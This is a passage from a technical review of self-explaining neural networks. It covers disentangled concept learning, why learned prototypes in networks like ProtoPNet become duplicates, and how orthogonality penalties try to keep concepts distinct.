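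The project's replacement, VaeSENN, uses two β-VAEs in sequence. The first learns "styles", such as the slant of the handwriting. Its decoder also receives the correct digit label, so the style code need not encode which digit it is. The second learns the concepts, and only these are used in the prediction. Its decoder also receives the styles, so the concepts need not encode slant.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, VaeSENN was about as accurate as SENN over a wide range of stability penalties. To judge grounding, the students plotted the concepts of 4,000 test images in two dimensions and found a smoother latent space than SENN's. VaeSENN also produced more recognisable pictures when they added random noise to the concept values and decoded the result. They found no clear advantage in diversity, which they judged by whether images of different digits formed separate clusters. They concede that this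 test may be too simple. Clusters can be well separated even if every concept is a mixture or two concepts are copies.

Their pictures of the style code suggest some duplication. When they varied one style value at a time for a four, the second value moved the horizontal bar up and down, but the first and third both seemed to rotate the digit. The β-VAE had apparently used two latents for rotation, so a reader would see two entries for it. That isn't necessarily a failure of independence, since Higgins and colleagues' β-VAE also used two latents for rotation, apparently as the sine and cosine of the angle.

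In a sequel, *Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, the same students, Günther, Höhn and Schnuck, dropped reconstruction and trained the encoder to place images of the same digit close together and images of different digits far apart. Accuracy again stayed in the same range. Small, deliberately chosen changes to an image could often move its concepts to those of another digit in SENN, but rarely in the new network. The new network was therefore more robust to such changes, but this test does not measure overlap between concepts.

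### When the concepts a person would choose are correlated

Suppose x₁ measures how hooked a bird's beak is and x₂ measures the size of its talons, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Birds of prey have both features, so let the correlation between x₁ and x₂ be 0.8, and let the score for "bird of prey" be y = x₁ + x₂. If concepts must be independent, the network can't use this pair, because x₁ and x₂ are correlated.

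One way to comply is to keep x₁ and replace x₂ with the part that x₁ doesn't predict, r = x₂ − 0.8x₁. This remainder has variance 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 and no correlation with x₁. If both features are normally distributed, it is fully independent of x₁. The score becomes

y = 1.8x₁ + r.

No information is lost, since x₂ = r + 0.8x₁. But while x₂ meant "large talons", r means "talons larger than this beak would lead you to expect", which few people would grasp at once. The weight on the beak has risen from 1 to 1.8 because it now includes the contribution of the part of talon size that the beak predicts. The two features originally counted equally, but now the beak accounts for 90% of the variance in the score (3.24 of 3.6).

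One could just as well keep the talons and replace the beak, or use the sum and difference of the two. The table shows the explanation each choice would produce for a bird with average talons and a beak one standard deviation more hooked than average.

| Concepts | Score | Contributions for this bird |
|---|---|---|
| Beak x₁, talons x₂ (correlated) | x₁ + x₂ | 1 and 0 |
| Beak x₁, remainder r = x₂ − 0.8x₁ | 1.8x₁ + r | 1.8 and −0.8 |
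| Talons x₂, remainder r′ = x₁ − 0.8x₂ | 1.8x₂ + r′ | 0 and 1 |
| Sum s = x₁ + x₂, difference d = x₁ − x₂ | s | 1 and 0 |

Every row gives a score of 1. In the second row, a reader who interprets r as talon size would conclude that the talons were evidence against a bird of prey, although their size is average.

Burgess and colleagues' account of β-VAE suggests which row the method would tend towards. They hypothesise that its latents align with components that contribute differently to reconstruction, because the encoder can give such components different precision only by assigning them to different latents. If beak and talons affect the pixels equally and separately, those components are the sum and the difference. The difference has only a ninth of the sum's variance, so β-VAE would drop it first as β rises, leaving the reader with a single concept, something like "looks like a bird of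 prey".

Chen and colleagues instead define separation for correlated factors as having latents that can each change the generated image on their own, even if the factors rarely vary separately in the data. They tested this with artificial faces that varied only in how far they turned sideways and up or down, making some combinations up to four times as common as others. Both β-VAE and β-TCVAE could still find the two factors, but any one training run was less likely to succeed overall, and β-TCVAE succeeded more often than β-VAE. So moderate correlation need not prevent a network from finding separate factors, though the independence penalty then penalizes the correct answer.

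### Why independence cannot single out the true factors

Three rows of the table contain uncorrelated pairs, and there are infinitely many more. If z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = r/0.6 are independent standard normal variables, rotating the (z₁, z₂) axes by any angle gives another pair of independent standard normal variables. For example, a 45° rotation gives (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, each of which mixes z₁ and z₂.

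Locatello and colleagues proved that this happens even when the true factors are independent and not normally distributed. For two or more independent factors z with any density p(z) = ∏p(zᵢ), there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every component of z almost everywhere. If the factors are continuous, one can construct such a function by converting each factor to a normal variable, rotating, and converting back.

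Two processes can generate the same photographs, one from z and the other from f(z), if the second undoes f before drawing the picture. A network trained only on the photographs cannot distinguish the two processes. If its concepts match the factors of one process, they completely mix the factors of the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the problem remains even with infinitely many images.

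The theorem means that a successful method must rely on some further assumption about the data and the model. Separation can still work in practice, because real images may have structure that makes one solution easier to learn than the rest. A method that favours that solution can succeed, as β-VAE did on the hearts and squares. The proof covers only independent factors, though *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) predicts a similar result for dependent ones.

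Locatello and colleagues also tested how dependable those assumptions are. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points each. Method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. They found no reliable way to recognise a good run without labels for the true factors. In 59.3% of cases, settings that had worked on another dataset, by the same measure, did at least as well as a randomly chosen model.

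Two training runs of a self-explaining network with the same settings may therefore give the reader different lists of concepts, and the reader can't use low measured dependence to tell which list is better.

### What class labels can add

The theorem assumes that the network receives only images. A self-explaining classifier also receives class labels, and Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, show that labels can provide much of the information that independence does not. They study when concepts are *identifiable*, meaning that any model that fits the data perfectly must recover them, apart from their order and the scale on which it measures them.

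In their setup, each class influences some of the concepts, and concepts need only be independent within a class. Their example is wings and feathers, which are related overall but become independent once you know that the animal is a bird. Independence within a class is also a much more natural condition for beaks and talons. A correlation of 0.8 between them is acceptable if it comes entirely from differences between species. A correlation within a species is still a problem, as when larger birds have both larger talons and more hooked beaks.

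Their first theorem gives conditions under which comparing two classes at a time lets a model separate the concepts found only in one class from all the concepts of the other. For example, cardinals are red and have a crest, while scarlet tanagers are red and have no crest, so comparing them would separate "crest" from "red".

To recover every concept that depends on class, they need a condition called *structural diversity*. For each concept there must be a group of classes in which exactly one class has that concept, while the other classes in the group have all the remaining concepts between them. Consider a collection with three concepts and four species:

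| | Cardinal | Scarlet tanager | Blue jay | Bald eagle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red plumage | yes | yes | no | no |
| Crest | yes | no | yes | no |
| Hooked beak | no | no | no | yes |

For "crest", the group of cardinal, tanager and eagle works because only the cardinal has a crest, while the tanager is red and the eagle has a hooked beak. For "red", the cardinal, blue jay and eagle work. Without the blue jay, every crested bird would be red, so the condition would fail for "red". It would still hold for "crest", and the pairwise theorem would still guarantee that "crest" does not mix with "red". Zheng and colleagues see this partial guarantee as a practical advantage over theorems that guarantee nothing unless their assumptions hold for every concept.

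The result doesn't assume a particular distribution for the concepts or formula for how they produce an image. According to Zheng and colleagues, earlier results needed other, stronger assumptions. Some assume that concepts are linearly related to the representation, and recover them only up to a linear transformation, so a recovered concept can still mix beak with talons. Others assume that the concepts' effects on the image add up, or that objects never hide one another. Another common approach needs 2n + 1 different classes or settings for n concepts, or eleven for five concepts.

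But the new theorem also requires that the concepts together determine the image completely, including properties such as lighting that have nothing to do with class. The model must match the distribution of images within each class exactly, and it must use no more links between classes and concepts than the true process does. The way concepts respond to class must also vary enough across the data. Without added conditions on how the class-independent properties affect the pixels, they can be recovered only as a group, not individually. SENN's five concepts cannot determine a photograph completely, and its classification loss doesn't model the images within each class. So labels alone don't give SENN, DiSENN or VaeSENN this guarantee.

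In experiments on artificial data, Zheng and colleagues' models recovered the true concepts more accurately than a baseline trained on data that did not meet the structural conditions. On real images, the researchers judged the concepts by eye. From photographs of pullovers, for example, their method found sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width. Some concepts in a collection of human faces stayed mixed, which the researchers attribute to classes sharing those concepts.

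They acknowledge the same limit for dog breeds defined only by overlapping features such as "barks" and "furry", where comparing breeds cannot isolate any one feature. Closely related bird species could pose the same problem if the species that share one marking also share the others.

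## Why learned prototypes become duplicates

Many self-explaining networks define a concept by a prototype, a learned vector that people can view as a training example or an image patch. The concept's value is how closely the input resembles the prototype, so the explanation takes the form "this looks like that". Because prototypes are easy to look at, researchers soon noticed that several of them often show the same thing, a problem known as *prototype collapse*. The loss that these networks minimise partly explains the problem. A more ambitious theory attributes it to the geometry of deep networks in general.

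### Prototypes of whole images

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) adds a layer of prototypes to an autoencoder. For handwritten digits, the encoder compresses an image of 784 pixels into a vector z of 40 numbers. The network learns 15 prototypes in the same space and computes the squared distance ‖z − pⱼ‖² from z to each prototype pⱼ. Each digit's score is a weighted sum of these distances, and the decoder can turn any prototype into a picture.

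Besides the classification and reconstruction errors, the loss contains two terms for the prototypes:

- R₁ is the squared distance from a prototype to the nearest training image, averaged over the prototypes. It keeps the prototypes realistic.
- R₂ is the squared distance from a training image to the nearest prototype, averaged over the images. It gives every image a prototype nearby.

Minimising R₂, as the standard clustering method k-means does, discourages duplicate prototypes as long as the encoded images are spread out. For example, if two encoded images lie at 0 and 2 on a line, placing both prototypes at 1 gives an R₂ of 1, whereas placing them at 0 and 2 gives an R₂ of 0.

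The network classified 99.22% of test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network of similar complexity. Three of its prototypes were sixes with different loops and angles, and one test image of a six was much closer to one of them than to the other two. Li and colleagues also trained a network with 11 prototypes to recognise the angle of a car in computer-generated images. When they removed R₂, some prototypes resembled each other, and the set no longer represented all the inputs.

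### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

A prototype of a whole image can't show which part of a bird mattered. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, therefore introduced ProtoPNet, whose prototypes represent patches. (This is a different group from the one behind β-TCVAE.) The network classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each of the 49 places.
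2. ProtoPNet compares each prototype p with the vector z at every place. The similarity is log((‖z − p‖² + 1)/(‖z − p‖² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. This number is the concept's value, and it measures how strongly the prototype appears somewhere in the photograph.
4. A weighted sum of these values gives the score for each species.

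The logarithm makes similarity rise sharply as a match becomes very close. Ignoring ε, reducing the squared distance from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the similarity from 2.4 to 4.6. In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 to a prototype of its wing. The weights on these similarities are the same for every photograph, unlike SENN's relevance scores.

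Chen and colleagues gave each of the 200 species in CUB ten prototypes, 2,000 in all, and trained the network in three stages. The first stage trains the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, while the weight from a prototype to its own species stays at 1 and its weight to every other species at −0.5. The second stage moves each prototype to the nearest patch vector from a training photograph of its species, so it can be shown as a real piece of a photograph. Chen and colleagues prove that if the prototypes move only a little, this step doesn't change correct predictions that had a large enough margin. The third stage adjusts the weights from prototypes to species.

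ProtoPNet classified cropped CUB photographs with 76.1% to 80.2% accuracy, depending on the underlying network. This was at most 3.5 points below the accuracy of the same network without prototypes. None of ProtoPNet's three training stages requires the ten prototypes of a species to differ from one another.

### What the loss rewards

The first stage minimises the classification loss plus weighted versions of two further terms, the cluster cost and the separation cost. For n training photographs, where photograph i shows species yᵢ, they are

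Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min over prototypes p of species yᵢ, min over places z in photograph i, of ‖z − p‖²

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min over prototypes p of all other species, min over places z in photograph i, of ‖z − p‖².

The cluster cost resembles R₂, but it also takes a minimum over places in the image. In Li and colleagues' network, the nearest prototype had to match the whole image, whereas ProtoPNet counts only the best match between any of the ten prototypes and any of the 49 places. If one head prototype closely matches every cardinal's head, the cluster cost is low wherever the other nine prototypes are.

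A second prototype lowers the loss only for photographs that it fits better than the first one does. As a result, two near-duplicates can give a lower loss than prototypes of two different parts. Suppose half the photographs of a species show the bird from the front and half in profile. Heads in the same pose have identical vectors, and the squared distance between the two poses is 0.40, so a prototype halfway between them has a squared distance of 0.10 from each. Wings vary more, and the squared distance from the wing prototype to the nearest patch is 0.30 in every photograph.

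| The species' two prototypes | Cost for frontal photographs | Cost for profile photographs | Cluster cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average head and an exact copy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average head and wing | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Frontal head and profile head | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the duplicate head prototype with a wing doesn't reduce the penalty, while having the two prototypes represent different versions of the head removes it entirely. Two head prototypes can be useful, for instance when the males and females of a species look different, but they don't show the reader the bird's other parts.

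The separation cost pushes prototypes away from the patches of other species. It never compares two prototypes of the same species, so it doesn't penalize duplicates either, and it may even make them more likely. If a cardinal's wing looks like a summer tanager's, a prototype on the wing raises the cost, while one on the cardinal's black face does not. If a species has only one distinctive part, its ten prototypes therefore have few good alternatives to that part.

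The classification loss can also favour duplicates. In the first stage, the weights within a species are all 1, so the similarities of its prototypes are simply added to its score. For the woodpecker, the head and wing prototypes together contribute 10.891, but two copies of the head prototype would contribute 12.998. The copies would also lower the scores of other species more, through the weights of −0.5. The loss doesn't always favour copies, because a wing prototype helps more than a second head prototype on photographs where the head is hidden or looks like another species' head. But once the network classifies a training photograph correctly, matching the part that matches best a second time is an easy way to increase the margin.

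The second stage can make the duplication exact by moving two prototypes to the same training patch, which gives them the same value on every photograph. Their weights are then as arbitrary as in the cardinal example with h₁ = h₂. The third stage's L1 penalty applies only to the weights from prototypes to other species, so it doesn't affect how two copies divide the weight for their own species.

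A successor to ProtoPNet had a similar problem on a smaller scale. In *Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021), each prototype consists of several parts that can shift to fit the bird's pose. The cluster cost again counts only the best prototype of the right species. Donnelly and colleagues add a margin that pushes different species further apart, but they note that it does not increase diversity within a species. Without a separate penalty to prevent it, the parts of a prototype often duplicated each other. In one comparison, accuracy was 86.4% with and without this penalty, which suggests that training for accuracy alone does little to remove the duplicates.

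### Duplicates in trained networks

The original ProtoPNet paper already showed signs of duplication. For a photograph of a Florida jay, the three nearest prototypes were all wings of that species, and for a cardinal they were all heads. Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that the latent space is well organised, since each prototype matched the right part of the right bird. It is good evidence for that, but it also means that the top three entries in the explanation all concern one part, possibly capturing different details of it.

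Besides the species with six of ten prototypes on nearly identical wing patterns, Lin and Wright describe the American goldfinch. Five of its ten ProtoPNet prototypes were on the background, and two or three were on the same wing pattern (the figure caption and the text give different numbers). They also trained ProtoPNet on FaceForensics++, a collection of manipulated face videos. Of the ten prototypes they show, eight were on the background and two were on cheeks.

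Lin and Wright use these examples to motivate their own model, so the examples don't show how common such severe duplication is. Their diversity score is a broader measure, on which 1 is best, and ProtoPNet scored only 0.152 on CUB. However, the score also falls when prototypes are spread unevenly over the bird's parts, even if no two of them use the same pixels. Lin and Wright attribute the redundancy to training objectives that have no explicit mechanism for diversity, which fits the calculations above.

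After training, Chen and colleagues remove prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of species. Such prototypes usually represent background. This test can't find duplicate wing prototypes, because the patches nearest to each copy all come from the correct species. Some later networks merge similar prototypes instead.

### The argument from neural collapse

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *This Looks Distinctly Like That* that duplicate prototypes have a more fundamental cause than a missing term in the loss. They call the duplication a "geometric inevitability" and derive it from *neural collapse*, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) documented in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*.

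Papyan and colleagues trained three types of network on seven image datasets and kept training them long after they classified almost every training image correctly. During this late phase, the vectors in the last layer before the classifier became nearly identical for all images of the same class. The class averages moved to equal distances from one another, as far apart as possible. The classifier's weights lined up with those averages, and it came to choose the class with the nearest average.

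Jia and colleagues apply the first of these findings to prototype networks. Let μ be the average feature vector of a class and Σ the covariance of its local features, meaning the vectors at every place in every image of the class. Their argument has three steps:

1. Late in training, cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, drives Σ to zero, so every local feature of the class approaches μ.
2. The prototypes have to match these features, so they all approach μ too.
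3. The matrix whose columns are the prototypes of the class therefore falls to rank one, which means that all its columns lie along a single direction.

Their remedy is to force the prototypes of each class to remain orthonormal.

If the first step is true, the last two follow. In ProtoPNet they follow almost automatically, because every prototype ends up as a patch vector from its own class. If all those patch vectors equaled μ, all ten prototypes would too.

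The first step is the doubtful one, because Papyan and colleagues measured one vector per image and not one per place. In many networks, including the usual versions of two of the three types they tested, ResNet and DenseNet, that vector is an average over all the places in the grid. The covariance of the local features then splits into two parts:

Σ = (covariance of the image averages) + (average covariance between places within an image).

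Neural collapse drives the first part to zero but does not constrain the second. Suppose every photograph of a cardinal has just two places, a head with vector a and a wing with vector b. Every image average is then (a + b)/2, so the averages have collapsed completely, but a and b can still differ by any amount. A network could store one prototype at a and another at b.

Unlike the networks in that study, ProtoPNet also doesn't average over places in the image before classifying. Its last layer receives the highest similarity for each of the 2,000 prototypes. If neural collapse occurred there in the form that Papyan and colleagues observed, every photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker would produce nearly the same list of similarities, with perhaps 6.5 for the head and 4.4 for the wing, but the species' ten prototypes could still differ from one another. It is uncertain whether collapse would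 occur at all, since ProtoPNet fixes its last layer during the first stage of training and adds the cluster and separation costs.

Parker, Onal and Stengel (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some degree of collapse in most layers, usually more in the deeper ones, so local features might collapse too. But this is again a loss of variation between images of the same class. Even if all images of cardinals had the same 7 × 7 grid, the vectors at different places in that grid could still differ.

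In *Feature Collapse*, Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2023) study local features directly and distinguish their collapse from neural collapse. In their account, a network gives the same vector to things that play the same role in its task, such as two patches of grass. They tested this on artificial sentences made from 1,200 words, divided equally into vegetables, dairy products and meats. Each of 1,000 classes had its own sequence of 15 word types, which might begin with dairy, vegetable, meat. After training, all the words of one type had nearly the same vector, but the three types remained well separated, at the corners of an equilateral triangle.

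By analogy, the vectors for all cardinals' heads should merge, but they should merge with the vectors for wings only if heads and wings play the same role. Different types of word could not play the same role in the sentence task, because the classes differed only in which type stood where. But a cardinal's head and wing might play the same role in ProtoPNet, because both are evidence for "cardinal" and taking the maximum over places discards where each was found. The network could in principle give both places one general "cardinal" vector. However, Laurent and colleagues prove their results only for the sentence task, and those results don't show that this must happen with birds.

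The known examples of duplication also don't look like complete collapse. If every place in every goldfinch photograph had the same vector, each prototype would match all 49 places equally well, and none could pick out a wing. But Lin and Wright found goldfinch prototypes on wings and on the background, and the woodpecker prototypes matched the head and the wing separately. These networks had gone at most part of the way towards the limit that Jia and colleagues describe.

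Jia and colleagues assume that local features collapse but do not show it. Their experiments measure accuracy and several properties of the explanations, but not how the spread of local features or the rank of the prototype matrix changes during training. Removing the orthonormality constraint made their network less accurate and its explanations worse. That result supports using the constraint, but it would be just as likely if the cluster cost caused the duplicates.

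Following a network through training could separate the two explanations. If neural collapse is responsible, duplicates should multiply late, after the training error has almost vanished, and the feature vectors at different places in each photograph should become more alike at the same time. If the loss terms are responsible, duplicates can form early, while heads and wings still have very different vectors. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) defines measures that would help: the average cosine distance between prototypes of the same class, the same distance for the local features nearest to those prototypes, and how far apart the prototypes' best matches are on the grid.

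The choice of remedy would depend on why prototypes become duplicates. If the only cause is that the loss doesn't compare prototypes of the same class, adding a penalty that compares them may be enough. Jia and colleagues expect cross-entropy to outweigh any such penalty late in training, so they impose orthonormality as a hard constraint.

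## Keeping concept vectors orthogonal

Most penalties that compare the prototypes of a class push their vectors to be orthogonal, meaning at right angles. Two orthogonal prototypes can't both match the same patch perfectly, but they can both match it partly, since a patch vector halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each.

### A penalty on angles

Let the rows of a matrix P be the prototypes of one species. The product PPᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of prototypes, with the squared length of each prototype on the diagonal. If the prototypes are orthonormal, PPᵀ equals the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty ‖PPᵀ − I‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of PPᵀ and those of I.

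Suppose a cardinal has two prototypes, p₁ = (1, 0) for the head seen from the front and p₂ = (0.8, 0.6) for the head in profile. Both have length 1, and their inner product is 0.8. It appears twice in PPᵀ, once for each order of the pair, so the penalty is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. In general, two prototypes of length 1 at an angle α have a penalty of 2cos²α. The last column of the table shows how steeply the penalty falls as the prototypes turn toward a right angle. This slope determines how hard training pushes them in that direction.

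| Angle between the prototypes | Penalty | Push toward a right angle, relative to the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (copies) | 2.00 | 0 |
| 5° | 1.98 | 0.17 |
| 45° | 1.00 | 1 |
| 85° | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 180° (opposites) | 2.00 | 0 |

The penalty is almost at its maximum for near-copies, but it pushes them apart only weakly because turning them slightly barely changes it. It doesn't push exact copies apart at all. However, training rarely starts from copies. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so ten random prototypes of length 1 in 128 dimensions have an expected penalty of only 90/128, or about 0.7, compared with 90 for ten copies. The penalty therefore mainly keeps prototypes that start apart from becoming similar.

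If the prototypes' lengths are not fixed, shrinking two identical prototypes to a length of 0.71 can also reduce their penalty from 2 to 1, but they remain just as redundant.

### TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet

TesNet, a 2021 successor to ProtoPNet, introduced orthogonality to prototype networks. As Donnelly and colleagues describe it, TesNet compares patches with prototypes by cosine similarity and has one loss term that pushes the prototypes within a class to be orthogonal. Other terms push the classes' regions of latent space apart.

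Deformable ProtoPNet extends the penalty from whole prototypes to their parts. In one version, each species has ten prototypes of four parts each, and the penalty compares all 40 parts with one another. A penalty on whole prototypes can miss repeated parts because the network represents a prototype by stacking its parts' vectors into one long vector. Suppose one prototype consists of a head and then a wing, and another of the same wing and then the same head. If the head and wing vectors are orthogonal, the two stacked vectors are too, so a penalty on whole prototypes is zero, but a penalty on parts would detect both copies.

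Donnelly and colleagues fix the length of every part, so shrinking the parts can't lower the penalty. In their experiments, adding the penalty usually maintained accuracy, but it reduced accuracy on CUB from 86.1% to 85.2% in the version without their margin between species.

Like ProtoPNet, the network later replaces each prototype with the features of the most similar patch in a training photograph. The orthogonality penalty applies only before this step, so the prototypes that the reader sees need not be orthogonal. Two orthogonal vectors can even be replaced by the same patch's features if that patch is the closest match to both.

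Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, compared these networks on whether each prototype consistently finds the same part of the bird. In every test photograph of the prototype's species, they drew a 72 × 72 pixel box around the place that best matched the prototype and noted which of 15 annotated parts fell inside. They counted a prototype as consistent if the same part was in the box in at least 80% of the photographs. Across five underlying networks, 15.1% to 31.6% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent, compared with 39.9% to 61.4% for Deformable ProtoPNet and 46.8% to 63.1% for TesNet.

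These improvements are large, but consistency doesn't measure diversity. It is calculated for each prototype separately, so ten copies of a reliable head detector would score 100%. The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of orthogonality. Huang and colleagues' own revision of ProtoPNet raised consistency from 15.1% to 52.9% on one underlying network, but it changed the similarity function and the training settings as well as adding the penalty.

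### ProtoVAE's centred penalty

Gautam and colleagues wrote their definition of diversity for ProtoVAE, a network that uses prototypes of whole images. An encoder turns an image into a vector, and the network compares this vector with several prototypes per class using ProtoPNet's similarity function. A linear layer turns the similarities into class scores. A decoder can turn the prototypes directly into pictures, so ProtoVAE never replaces them with training images.

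Its loss has three parts: the classification error, a variational autoencoder loss that gathers the images of a class around that class's prototypes, and an orthonormality penalty. Gautam and colleagues subtract each class's average prototype from the prototypes in that class before applying the penalty. The penalty therefore constrains how the prototypes differ from their average, but not where the class is in latent space.

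This subtraction makes exact orthonormality impossible. If a class has M prototypes φ₁, …, φ_M with average φ̄, the centred vectors cⱼ = φⱼ − φ̄ add up to zero. Each is therefore determined by the others, so they span at most M − 1 dimensions, which is too few for M orthonormal vectors.

The lowest possible penalty follows from the matrix G of inner products cᵢ · cⱼ. The penalty ‖G − I‖² equals the sum of (λ − 1)² over the M eigenvalues λ of G. Since the centred vectors add up to zero, one eigenvalue is zero and contributes 1 to the sum. The penalty therefore can't fall below 1 per class, and it reaches 1 only when all the other eigenvalues equal 1. In that case

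cᵢ · cᵢ = 1 − 1/M and cᵢ · cⱼ = −1/M for i ≠ j.

The cosine between any two centred prototypes is then −1/(M − 1). For the five prototypes per digit that Gautam and colleagues use on MNIST, it is −1/4, an angle of about 104°. (Their printed formula for the average omits the division by M, but the text calls it a mean, and the calculation here follows the text.)

These vectors point to the corners of a regular simplex, the general form of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. Subtracting the average from M orthonormal vectors produces the same arrangement, so every pair of prototypes is √2 apart, just as orthonormal vectors are. The floor of 1 is harmless in training because a constant doesn't affect the gradient, but the prototypes themselves can be far from orthogonal. If a class is centred at a distance of 10 from the origin and its five prototypes differ only in directions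 perpendicular to the line from the origin to that centre, the original prototypes have a cosine of 0.99 with each other even when the penalty is at its minimum.

The penalty also sets the same target distance for every class, regardless of how much the images in that class vary. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that every class has the same number of prototypes, even though fours vary more than ones. Five prototypes of a one would have to be as far apart as five prototypes of a four. PanVAE, the network from *Pantypes*, instead rewards prototypes for spreading out over the data.

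Gautam and colleagues compared ProtoVAE with other models built on the same encoder. The accuracies are averages over four runs, in per cent:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | SENN | ProtoPNet | ProtoVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.2 | 98.8 | 94.7 | 99.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 91.5 | 88.3 | 85.4 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 83.9 | 76.3 | 67.8 | 84.6 |
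| QuickDraw (sketches) | 86.7 | 79.3 | 58.7 | 87.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.3 | 91.5 | 88.6 | 92.2 |

ProtoVAE matches or slightly exceeds the ordinary network on most of these datasets. On QuickDraw, ProtoPNet used one uninformative training image for five of its ten lion prototypes and a second image for the other five, while ProtoVAE's lion prototypes varied. But ProtoVAE also has a decoder and a different training procedure, and its prototypes can be any vectors in latent space, so the table doesn't show how much orthonormality contributed.

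An ablation on MNIST gives more direct evidence. Without the orthonormality penalty, the prototypes collapsed to the centre of their class and accuracy fell from 99.4% to 99.2% (each with a standard deviation of 0.1 points). The penalty thus visibly changed the concepts but barely affected accuracy, much as in Deformable ProtoPNet.

The same ablation shows that the orthonormality penalty can reduce accuracy when the term that gathers images around the prototypes is missing. Accuracy fell to 58.8% when Gautam and colleagues removed that term, but recovered to 98.9% when they also removed the penalty. This is possibly because the penalty forces the prototypes apart regardless of where the images are, so something else has to keep the images and prototypes together.

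### Distance and cosine penalties for text

Models that classify text with prototypes use similar penalties. Hong, Baek and Wang (2020), in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, introduced ProtoryNet, which matches each sentence of a review to its nearest prototype and predicts the review's sentiment from the resulting sequence. To keep the prototypes apart, they penalise the smallest distance d between any two of them:

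diversity loss = σ(η(δ − d)),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, δ is the desired minimum distance, and η controls how sharply the penalty changes. They set both δ and η to 1. The loss is then 0.73 for exact copies, 0.5 at the desired distance and 0.27 at twice that distance, so it keeps pushing the closest pair apart well after the pair has met the requirement. Only the closest pair contributes at any moment, out of 19,900 pairs when there are 200 prototypes.

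Two prototypes can be far apart without both representing something. On Amazon reviews, 92 of the 200 prototypes were not the nearest prototype to any validation sentence. Hong and colleagues suspect that the diversity loss caused this. If a few prototypes are enough to cover the sentences, the rest still have to be at least δ away and may end up far from all the data. Removing 186 prototypes and retraining the later layers left accuracy unchanged at 91.8%.

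Orthogonality also doesn't guarantee that a person would consider two concepts different. Of the 15 prototypes that Hong and colleagues kept for restaurant reviews, one is about a kitchen that hadn't started on the customer's order, and another is about ordering taking forever. Many readers would consider both to be complaints about slow service.

ProtoLens, from *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification Through Prototype Learning* (Wei and Zhu, 2024), matches prototypes to shorter pieces of text. The paper defines the diversity loss as the sum of 1 − cos(pᵢ, pⱼ) over all pairs of different prototypes, and adds it with a positive weight to the total loss that training minimises. As printed, this term has the wrong sign. Each pair contributes 0 if the two prototypes point in the same direction, 1 if they are orthogonal and 2 if opposite, so minimising the sum pulls the prototypes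 together.

Wei and Zhu nevertheless report that removing the term reduced accuracy on all five of their datasets, for example from 96.2% to 93.1% on Yelp reviews. The code may use the opposite sign from the paper, but we can't tell from accuracy alone. If the signs match, the term improved accuracy while making the prototypes more alike, so the ablation isn't evidence that diversity helps.

Reversing the sign would not fully solve the problem, because the cosines in the sum are not squared. For K prototypes of length 1, the sum of the cosines over all ordered pairs is ‖p₁ + … + p_K‖² − K, so it is lowest whenever the prototypes add up to zero. Four prototypes at the corners of a regular tetrahedron add up to zero, but so do two copies of "great film" and two copies of a vector pointing in the opposite direction. A sentiment classifier could easily end up with the second arrangement. Squaring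 the cosines, as the orthogonality penalty does, would penalize the copies.

### Duplicates across classes

The orthogonality penalties in TesNet, Deformable ProtoPNet and ProtoVAE apply only within a class. If the cardinal and summer tanager classes both have the same red-wing prototype, each class's penalty can still be zero.

Extending strict orthogonality to all classes is impossible at the usual sizes. ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes for CUB, ten for each of 200 species. A 128-dimensional space can hold only 128 mutually orthogonal vectors, enough for 12 species. Even 512 dimensions, the most that Chen and colleagues used, are enough for only 51.

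But this shortage doesn't force prototypes to be duplicates. The average squared cosine between 2,000 different vectors in 128 dimensions must be at least

(2000 − 128) / (128 × 1999) ≈ 0.0073,

which corresponds to a typical cosine of only about 0.09. All the prototypes could be close to orthogonal, just not exactly so.

Trained prototypes are much less spread out than that. Huang and colleagues counted how many prototypes from other species had a cosine above 0.6 with a given prototype. In networks with 64-dimensional prototypes and the within-class penalty, each prototype had an average of 3.9 to 7.3 such neighbors, depending on the underlying network. Random 64-dimensional vectors would almost never be so close. The closeness is more likely to come from related species looking alike than from a lack of room, since the lowest possible typical cosine is about 0.12.

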